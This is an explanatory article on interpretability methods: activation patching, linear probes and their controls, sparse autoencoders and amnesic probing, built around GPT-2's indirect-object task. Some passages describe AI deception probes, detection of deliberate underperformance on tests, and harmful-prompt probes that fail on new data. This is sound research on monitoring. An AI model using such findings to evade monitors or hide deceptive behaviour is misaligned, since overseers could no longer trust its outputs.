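# Finding concepts and finding procedures in neural networks: probes, circuits and edge attribution

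## Two questions to ask of a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers a network produces between input and output, and often change some of them to see what happens. One of the field's most studied examples is a sentence with its last word missing: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The missing word is "Mary", the indirect object, who receives the drink. John is the subject, who gives it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on 100,000 sentences of this pattern. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

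That success leaves two questions open. Does the network encode who the subject is, meaning that we could recover this fact from its internal numbers? And what steps does it take to arrive at "Mary"?

We can't answer either question from the output alone, because several rules produce it. "Name the first person mentioned" gives "Mary" here, but fails when the sentence begins "When John and Mary". "Name whoever is not the subject of the last clause" works in both orders. So does "name whoever appears only once", which doesn't involve grammar. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the subject of the last clause is always the repeated name, so the last two rules always give the same answer.

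To answer the question about the subject, a researcher starts from a concept, a property that people can name and label. The researcher then usually trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the network's internal numbers. To answer the question about steps, a researcher usually looks for a circuit, the part of the network responsible for the behaviour, and then tries to work out what each piece does.

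### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a running sum of vectors, each 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, called the residual stream. The stream starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each of the twelve layers then adds to it twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ in a form that shortens to

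$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting encoding, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the contributions of layer $k$. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) An activation is any vector of numbers that some part of the network produces while processing an input. The whole stream after layer 5 is an activation, and so is the contribution of one head.

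Attention heads are the only parts that move information between token positions. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, twelve per layer. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with the "key" vectors at that position and every earlier one, giving larger weights to better matches. It then takes a weighted mix of information from those positions and adds it to the stream at the current position. Researchers say that a head attends to a token when it gives that token a large weight. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block) works on each position separately and passes the stream through a nonlinear function. The network has to produce its answer at the last token, "to", and "Mary" is about a dozen tokens earlier, so some attention head must move information about her to a later position.

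After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns them into probabilities. Most work on the Mary and John sentence uses the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56. With a difference of that size, the network gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

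Every component reads from the stream and adds to it, so we can draw the network as a computational graph whose nodes are the input, the heads, the MLP blocks and the logits. An edge joins two nodes when one reads the other's output. Because the stream passes everything along, each component has an edge to every component in every later layer. A circuit is a subgraph proposed as responsible for a behaviour. Heads and MLP blocks are convenient nodes, but Barez and colleagues' definition also allows features, which are structures that represent a concept, such as directions in an activation.

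### Activation patching

The basic experiment for finding either a concept or a circuit is activation patching, in which we replace an activation with its value from another input and measure how the output changes. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe it as three runs of the network. They call the two inputs "clean" and "corrupted", though "original" and "counterfactual" are plainer names.

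1. In the original run, the network processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the counterfactual run, it processes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". One name has changed, and the right answer is now "John".
3. In the patched run, it processes the counterfactual sentence again, but at one chosen place, say the output of a single head, the researcher overwrites the activation with the one saved from the original run.

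If the patched run moves back towards "Mary", the overwritten activation carried something that matters to the choice between the names. Zhang and Nanda express the effect as a fraction of the distance between the first two runs, with LD standing for the logit difference between "Mary" and "John":

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

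If the difference is +3 on the original sentence and −3 on the counterfactual, and patching one head brings it to 0, that head's effect is 0.5. Repeating this for all 144 heads shows which ones the relevant information passes through.

One can also run the experiment in reverse and put counterfactual activations into the original run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions test different things. Restoring the right answer shows that an activation was sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and losing the right answer shows that the activation was necessary. If the network needs two heads at once, restoring only one of them won't recover the answer, but corrupting either one will spoil it.

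A patch can reveal only what differs between the two inputs, so the result depends on the choice of counterfactual. The one above changes both the right answer and whether that name came first or second in the opening clause. The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" also changes the right answer to "John" but keeps the answer in the same position. A head that tracks only the positions of the names would show an effect with the first counterfactual and none with this one. If "Alice" gives the drink instead, no name repeats, and the patch picks out the parts of the network that deal with repetition. None of these counterfactuals reveals the parts that register only that the text is English or that a name should come next.

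### How researchers have drawn the distinction

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the field by where the search starts. Reverse engineering splits the network into parts and then "identifies the roles of network components". Concept-based interpretability starts with a role and looks for the components that fill it. In the Mary and John example, reverse engineering would take a particular head and try to find out what it does, while the concept-based approach would take "John is the subject" and look for where the network represents it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the concept-based approach can find only concepts that somebody has already thought to look for.

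In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) distinguish two kinds of interpretation by what the researcher hopes to find. Semantic interpretation looks for what a network represents and uses, while algorithmic interpretation looks for the operations it performs on those representations. They adapt the scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation, the representations and algorithms that achieve it, and the physical machinery that carries them out. Both kinds of interpretation belong to Marr's middle level, which may be part of why people so easily conflate them.

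These two divisions are similar but not identical. For example, they classify sparse autoencoders differently. These are models that learn, without labels, to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues count them as reverse engineering because nobody specifies a concept in advance, whereas Davies and Khakzar count them as semantic interpretation because they produce a list of things that the network represents. The two questions about Mary and John follow Davies and Khakzar's division more closely.

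*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) further distinguishes two ways of explaining a procedure. In the paper's terms, an explanation needs a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its location in the network. A "where-then-what" study finds a circuit and then interprets it. A "what-then-where" study starts with a candidate algorithm and then searches the activations for its intermediate results. Wang and colleagues' description of the task could serve as a candidate: list the names, strike out any that repeat, and output the one that is left. Researchers would then search for activations that behave like "the repeated name". This is very close to looking for a concept, but the algorithm also specifies what should determine the concept's value and what that value should determine.

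Researchers also use this split when they score their methods. The benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has one track for finding circuits and another for finding "causal variables", meaning concepts that play a part in a hypothesised algorithm. Both tracks measure success by patching in activations from counterfactual inputs.

In practice, each approach relies partly on the other. Before a circuit study can trace the network's own structure, someone must decide that "indirect object identification" is a thing the network does and collect sentences that exercise it, which is why Sharkey and colleagues call this step concept-based. The choice of counterfactual narrows the task further. In an example from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, replacing a name with a random one changes the task from producing the right name to choosing the right name over a random one.

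Knowing a circuit can also help researchers find concepts. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes four heads in layers 7 and 8 whose output steers later heads away from the repeated name. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), that output mainly signals whether the name to avoid came first or second in the opening clause. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues tried to separate this position signal from the identity of the name, using counterfactuals that changed one, the other or both. When they worked with whole heads, the best match assigned position to three of the four and identity to the remaining one. Picking out directions within the heads reduced the mean squared error between the logit difference that their hypothesised algorithm predicted and the one that the network produced, from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity.

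An error of about 2 corresponds to a typical miss of nearly 1.5 logits, so this account is rough, but it is evidence that the network encodes both facts in partly separable form. Because the test works by changing the output, it is also evidence about the procedure, namely that some later part of the network uses these signals to produce a name. Barez and colleagues make the general point that probes alone show only what can be decoded from activations, and that probing becomes mechanistic when researchers use the directions it finds to intervene on the network.

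### What would count as an answer

The weaker answer to the question about the subject is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a probe at a stated place in the network can predict who the subject is in sentences it wasn't trained on. The stronger answer is that the network uses the concept. In that case, if a researcher changes the activation so that it encodes Mary as the subject, the network should answer "John", as it does when Mary really is the subject.

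Finding information in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues note that one can successfully train a probe on activations with no causal connection to the output. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found a feature in GPT-2 small that closely tracked the model's failures on this task, but removing the feature did not restore the right answers.

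An answer to either question also has to identify the right concept. In the evidence from the four heads, the same name is both the subject and the repeated name, so we can't tell which of the two the network encodes. To separate them, we need a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John's sister gave a drink to", where John's name repeats but his sister is the subject.

Answering the question about steps requires both an algorithm and a circuit. Anyone could write "strike out the repeated name" without examining the network, and a list of attention heads doesn't explain what the heads do. Méloux and colleagues therefore define an explanation as a circuit plus a mapping that translates the circuit's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. They also want the mapping to be consistent. Suppose the activations at one stage translate to "the repeated name is John".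 Running the network forward from those activations and translating the result should give the same value as running the algorithm forward from "the repeated name is John". Méloux and colleagues showed on very small networks that more than one explanation can meet this standard.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. They equate an algorithm with a complete causal graph that explains how the network will generalise, so an account of the steps has to hold on inputs that weren't used to find it. The sentence about John's sister could test this. If the network strikes out repeated names, it should favour "Mary" about as strongly as before, but if it avoids the subject, there is no basis for favouring either name, since the sister could be handing the drink to Mary or to John. Someone who claims to know the procedure should be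 able to predict which will happen before running the network.

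## Finding a concept with a probe

A researcher can train a probe on GPT-2 small's activations to find out whether the model encodes who gives the drink. The researcher defines the concept, builds a dataset, chooses a place in the network, fits the classifier and tests it on new examples. Fitting is quick and takes little compute, and most mistakes come from the three steps before it.

### Training the probe

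The definition must be a rule that determines every example's label. Here, a sentence could be labeled 1 if John gives the drink and 0 if anyone else does. Vaguer concepts need narrowing first. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) searched Meta's LLaMA-2 language models for a representation of truth. They restricted "truth" to simple, uncontroversial factual statements on subjects the models had very likely learned about, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]".

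The dataset should have about the same number of examples for each label, and any other feature that varies should be equally common under both. If John comes first in every sentence with the label 1, a probe can score perfectly by detecting word order. Swapping the names in half the sentences removes that shortcut. The probe could still rely on repetition, because the giver's name is always the repeated one, so the researcher also needs sentences like the one about John's sister.

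A probe trained to tell true statements from false ones could instead detect probable text. Across the statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the statement. Marks and Tegmark therefore added versions containing "not", for which the correlation was −0.63, because the model still rates "France" as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detects only probable text will tend to get these negated statements wrong.

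The next choice is which layer and token position to read. Attention in GPT-2 uses only the current and earlier tokens, so no activation before the second "John" can encode that he gives the drink. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 datasets and normally read the activation at the last token, by which point the network has processed the whole text.

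Activation patching can narrow the choice further. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", in a prompt that ended by asking for a verdict. They patched in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one layer and position at a time. The verdict shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE" when they patched the city's name, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt, where the activations already encoded the answer. The end of the statement seemed most likely to encode whether it was true, so they took the layer 15 activation at the punctuation mark. At the last word, the main differences between activations sometimes reflected only which word it was, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

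The usual classifier is logistic regression. It gives each number in the activation $x$ a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the label is 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

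where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights. A simpler probe needs no optimisation. It takes the average activation of the examples with label 1, subtracts the average of those with label 0, and uses the difference as its direction:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

(A researcher who has equal classes and subtracts the overall mean from every activation needs no offset.)

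Marks and Tegmark argue that the difference of means identifies the direction along which a network encodes a concept better than logistic regression does. Suppose the network encodes truth along one direction and some other feature along a direction that isn't perpendicular to it. Logistic regression will tilt $w$ away from the truth direction to cancel the other feature's interference, which improves classification on that dataset. In their experiments the two probes classified about equally well, but intervening along the difference of means changed the model's output more. For test data that resemble the training data, they also offer a version of the difference-of-means probe that includes the tilt, $\sigma(\theta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations around their class means. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tries two other common classifiers: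 a linear support vector machine, which puts the boundary as far as possible from both classes, and a small MLP, which can draw curved boundaries.

The last step is to score the probe on examples that were not used to fit it or choose its settings. Besides accuracy, many papers report the AUC (or AUROC), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

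### Controls

An accuracy of 97% on held-out data may still reflect the probe more than the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined this with ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept wherever it occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For a linear probe and an MLP probe with one hidden layer, it came to

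$$\text{linear: } 97.2 - 71.2 = 26.0 \qquad\qquad \text{MLP: } 97.3 - 92.8 = 4.5$$

The MLP probe was 0.1 points more accurate, but it memorised random tags almost as well as it predicted real ones, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe used it to predict the part of speech.

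A random-label control has to test for the shortcut that a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work as a patch. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which leaves position as the only clue to the label. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

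Control tasks do not suit every kind of probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. According to the paper, accuracy on random labels does not necessarily come from the probe alone, because the representation may help too.

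Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure of effort. Imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next batch, in which a label that the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. With $K$ possible labels, $n$ examples in all and $m$ of them in the first batch, the total is

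$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{j=m+1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j}$$

where $q_j$ is the probability that the probe trained on all earlier batches gave to the correct label of example $j$. A pattern that the probe can pick up from a few examples gives a short code, and one that it has to memorise gives a long code. On ELMo's first layer, an MLP probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, while the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. On the embedding layer, which encodes words without context, the probe was actually more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173.

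Another control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, as Zhang and Bowman (2018) did with a recurrent network in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. The untrained network scored within 3 percentage points of their best trained model on parts of speech, and within 8 on a finer set of more than 1,300 grammatical tags. When they gave the probes only 1% of the labelled data, the untrained network fell behind every trained one, and even behind the rule of always choosing a word's most common tag. They attribute its good scores to memorisation. An untrained network still passes along the identities of nearby words, and with enough data a probe can memorise which combinations go with which tags. Description length also shows the difference between trained and untrained networks. In Voita and Titov's comparison, trained and untrained versions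 of ELMo scored 97.8% and 95.7%, but their description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

None of these controls can detect a flaw that the training and test data share. Detecting one requires test data from another source. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but fell by as much as 99 points on new datasets. One probe on Gemma 3 27B fell from 99.4% to 0.0% when tested on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, so it classified essentially all of them as harmless.

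### The dispute over complexity

Selectivity favours simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that one should always use the best probe available, however complex. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the label $T$ and the activation $R$, which is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

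$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about $T$ without the activation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty with it. We can't compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but the average loss of any probe $q$, written $H_q(T \mid R)$, is at least as large. A probe with lower loss therefore gives a closer estimate. On this view, there is no difference between a representation encoding the concept and a probe learning the task.

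Pimentel and colleagues also point out that BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, almost certainly produces different activations for any two different sentences, so one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. By their definition, the activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same is true of any network that preserves its input, trained or not, so finding that the information is present tells us almost nothing about the network. They conclude that the field needs a formal definition of how easily information can be extracted. They also propose measuring how much an activation adds to a control, which is a version of the activation stripped of context. For parts of speech, BERT's estimated information exceeded the control's in only five of eleven languages.

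The two camps differ less in practice than in their arguments. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) shows that Hewitt and Liang's random labels and Pimentel and colleagues' stripped activations lead to equivalent errors, apart from irrelevant terms, and to largely the same choice of probes. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity.

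A powerful probe estimates how much information about a concept is present in a network, while a weak one measures how easily that information can be read. Someone searching for a concept usually needs a weak probe, because the information is almost certainly present. But a weak probe can miss something real. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, the simplest kind scored 89.0% and an MLP with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. The MLP's selectivity was only 1.9, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from ELMo rather than the probe. Plotting accuracy against probe complexity at least shows the trade-off.

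### How a probe finds the wrong thing

Wang, Wei and colleagues traced their probes' failure to wording. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counted words and short phrases in the prompts and used no activations, usually scored above 95% on the original datasets. The researchers then had GPT-4o make the malicious prompts harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified most of these as malicious, with accuracies between 8% and 37%. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to 83–100%. The probes had learned how people phrase malicious requests in those datasets. They had also learned some of the vocabulary, since they misclassified 40–80% of harmless prompts like "How to kill a Python process".

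A network may still represent a concept when a probe for it fails in this way. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios and applied them to insider trading and to deliberate underperformance on tests. A search found 8 to 15 directions in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and a probe trained on the role-playing scenarios using only those directions worked nearly as well on the new data as one trained on that data. But the search used labels from the new data, and the simpler rankings the paper tried did not find those directions.

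Probes can easily find accidental patterns in high dimensions. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) explains a theorem of Thomas Cover's, which implies that a flat boundary in 1,000 dimensions can separate virtually any labelling of up to about 2,000 points, even a random one. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the limit is about 1,500 sentences, and perfect accuracy on a smaller training set is not evidence that the probe has found a concept.

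Held-out data can reveal that a probe relies on a pattern found only in the training set, but not that it relies on an accidental pattern found in both. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 objects on an image classifier, ResNet50, with 100 images per object. Every probe separated its training images perfectly, and the average test accuracy was 81%. For each object, they then trained a second probe, using as positive examples images that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing the object. The second "horse" probe, for example, was trained without any images of horses. The second probes still averaged 74% accuracy, and their directions were similar to those of the first, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Much of the first probes' accuracy evidently came from things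 that tend to appear alongside the object.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why logistic regression is prone to this. If the activations vary a lot along some direction, a small weight is enough to separate the classes along it. The penalty on the probe's weights works out as

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

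where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $k$ and $v_k$ is how heavily the probe relies on that direction after rescaling. Relying on a high-variance direction is cheap, and spurious clues often lie along such directions. The bias remains without an explicit penalty when the classes are separable, because gradient descent then tends towards the small-weight solution anyway.

Their remedy is whitening, which transforms the activations so that all directions have equal variance. It improved robustness in simulations and on standard benchmarks. Marks and Tegmark's $\Sigma^{-1}$ correction is closely related, but they apply it only when the test data resemble the training data, whereas Holstege and colleagues recommend whitening when they don't. It seems wise to try the probe both with and without whitening on shifted data.

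Another quick check is to run the probe on unrelated concepts, where it should do no better than chance. The binary probes in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), trained on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, passed this check and scored almost perfectly on their own concepts.

Checking a probe won't reveal a concept that nobody labelled. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A researcher listing the concepts needed to recognise a fish would probably have included fins and scales but not fingers.

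### Searching without labels

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which reduces the need for labels. The researcher supplies pairs of statements with opposite truth values, without marking which is true, and the method finds a direction along which the two statements in each pair are far apart. The researcher still has to choose the concept before writing the pairs, and the direction may represent something other than truth if the statements also differ consistently in another way. Marks and Tegmark report that CCS probes have trouble generalising, especially on models that predict text from left to right, such as GPT-2.

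Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn a dictionary of features without being given a concept to look for. To use one as a concept detector, Kantamneni and colleagues passed activations from Gemma 2 9B through an SAE, picked the 16 or 128 features whose average value differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic probe to those alone. If SAE features match the concepts the network uses, such a probe should need less data and cope better with noise. They compared it with five ordinary methods, including plain logistic regression, and chose the method for each dataset by its performance on validation data. This procedure selected the SAE probe for 14 of 113 datasets, and including it among the options slightly lowered the average test score. Including it also brought no average benefit when data were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

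Earlier work had reported an advantage for SAE probes that combined features from every token. Kantamneni and colleagues at first reproduced it. These probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets, while SAE probes that read only the last token did so on 2.2%. But the ordinary probes in this comparison read only the last token. When they could read every token, the share of datasets on which the SAE probes won fell from 19.6% to 8.7%.

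SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression on shifted data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. The automatic descriptions of features are sometimes wrong. A feature that picked out Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors".

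These results concern concepts that somebody had already labelled, but the main attraction of SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody has labelled. The evidence is more favourable to SAEs when the goal is to notice something unexpected. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a feature that responded to punctuation led Kantamneni and colleagues to discover that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe, run over a large body of text, revealed the same flaw. But on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single SAE feature did much better than logistic regression on the examples that a majority of three language models judged to be mislabelled.

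### Why linear probes work so well

Logistic regression was hard to beat on more than a hundred varied tasks, which is surprising given how nonlinear a transformer is. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) give an architectural reason for this in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. Attention heads copy information out of the residual stream through a linear map, and the final conversion into logits is also linear. Suppose such a map reads a feature from the activation $h$ as $w \cdot h$. If two contexts produce the same reading, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$, so whatever the map reads must lie along $w$ in every context, where a linear probe can find it.

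They also predict that the activation for a concept's word should point in the concept's direction. In 91.5% of Llama 3 8B's attention heads, the activation for a country's name was closer to the activations for descriptions of that country, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", than to those for descriptions of other countries.

The theorem assumes that a linear map can recover the feature, so it can't show that all features are linear. MLP blocks apply a nonlinear function to their input and could in principle use more complicated encodings. Still, the theorem gives a reason to start with a linear probe, because anything the probe can read is in a form that an attention head could also read.

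### What high and low accuracy show

High accuracy on held-out data shows only that a classifier of this kind can predict these labels from this layer and position, on data like these. Good selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, and much higher accuracy than on an untrained network is evidence that training produced the pattern. Success on data with different topics and wording makes it more plausible that the probe has found the concept rather than something correlated with it. Testing whether the network uses the concept requires intervening on the activations.

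Low accuracy supports even fewer conclusions. The network may lack the concept, encode it in another layer or at another token, or encode it in a form that the probe can't decode. Saurez and colleagues created an example of the last case by training a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP instead of the usual linear step from activations to answer. In one run, the network got about 95% of new problems right, while a linear probe on the activations that fed the MLP was right about 20% of the time. Those activations contained the answer, and the network was using it. In other training runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded.

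## Testing whether the network uses the concept

A successful probe shows that an activation carries information about a concept. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare this to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond. The ripples carry information about the word, but nobody would say that the pond represents it. According to what they call mainstream theories of representation, an activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, it influences behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and the network can sometimes get the feature wrong. Probes test only the first condition, and interventions test the second.

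### Decodable is not the same as used

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared probing with activation patching in a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the patches for the final classification. They trained a 12-layer model to count one to ten black shapes on an otherwise empty grid until it made no mistakes. Each shape filled either one patch or a row of three.

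Their main example is a pair of images. One contains a square and a rectangle, so the right answer is 2, and the other contains only the square. What patching did depended on the layer:

- In the early layers, copying the rectangle's activations into the image without it changed the answer from 1 to 2. Copying empty patches over the rectangle changed the answer from 2 to 1.
- In the middle layers, copying the square's activation from the two-shape image into the one-shape image also changed the answer from 1 to 2, although both images contain the square. The reverse patch changed 2 to 1. By this depth, the square's activation must have carried something about the whole image.
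- In the final layers, patching the shapes' tokens did nothing, and patching the CLS token changed the answer.

Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single token. On the shapes' tokens, the probes were inaccurate in the middle layers, where patching changed the answer, and more than 90% accurate in the final layers, where it didn't. On the CLS token, they were about 90% accurate in the middle layers, where patching that token still had no effect. The patching results held on 20 image pairs. When the rectangle's middle-layer activation from an image with three shapes was patched into an image with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The activation seems to raise the count without specifying it exactly, which fits the probes' low accuracy in those layers.

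There is very strong evidence here that the network leaves some decodable information unused. A standard vision transformer classifies from the CLS token alone, so the shapes' tokens can't affect the classification after the last attention step. The evidence that the network uses information that is hard to decode is weaker, because the probes had about 750 training images for ten classes, with 768 numbers per activation. More data or a nonlinear probe might have done better in the middle layers.

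Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a subtler mismatch in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, between the features that line up with a probe and those that appear to affect the model's answers. They told the model to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true. A linear probe on layer 20 separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the same activations into 16,384 features, which they ranked in two ways. One ranking used $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely feature $i$'s direction $d_i$ lines up with the probe's weights $w$. The other used the gradient of the gap between the "True" and "False" logits, which estimates how strongly each feature affects the answer. The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common, though this is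 more than the two or three expected by chance.

They then removed 16 features at a time and counted how often the answer switched between "True" and "False". They also measured how much the probe's score changed relative to its normal size.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe score, counting how strongly each feature fires | 17.6% | 0.40 |
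| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features best aligned with the probe moved the probe's score three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but they changed half as many answers. A feature can align closely with the probe and still matter little because it rarely fires.

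However, the paper's title is stronger than its results. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model uses some of what this probe reads, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features are responsible. The comparison also covers only one layer of one model, and the gap narrowed on statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used for ranking. On those statements, the features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, while an equal number of features high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5%.

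In a test on 800 statements, removing the features also changed answers mostly in one direction. 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The removal took away evidence for "True" but did not make the model honest.

### Erasing the concept

If a network uses a concept, then removing the concept from its activations should hurt its performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test:

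1. Train a linear probe for the concept.
2. Delete the directions that the probe relies on from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, delete its directions too, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and measure its performance.

Amnesic Probing tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting the directions that encode it from the activations BERT predicts words from. A probe could identify a word's part of speech, out of 12, with 92.3% accuracy. Erasing part of speech cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A probe could also tell whether a word started a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing the most common label, but erasing that information left word-prediction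 accuracy at 94.2%, slightly higher than before. Across six grammatical and semantic properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much erasing the property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

In these experiments, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When the word was masked, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and erasing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, while the matching random deletions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. So BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries at this stage. It may also use them in earlier layers, which this test would miss.

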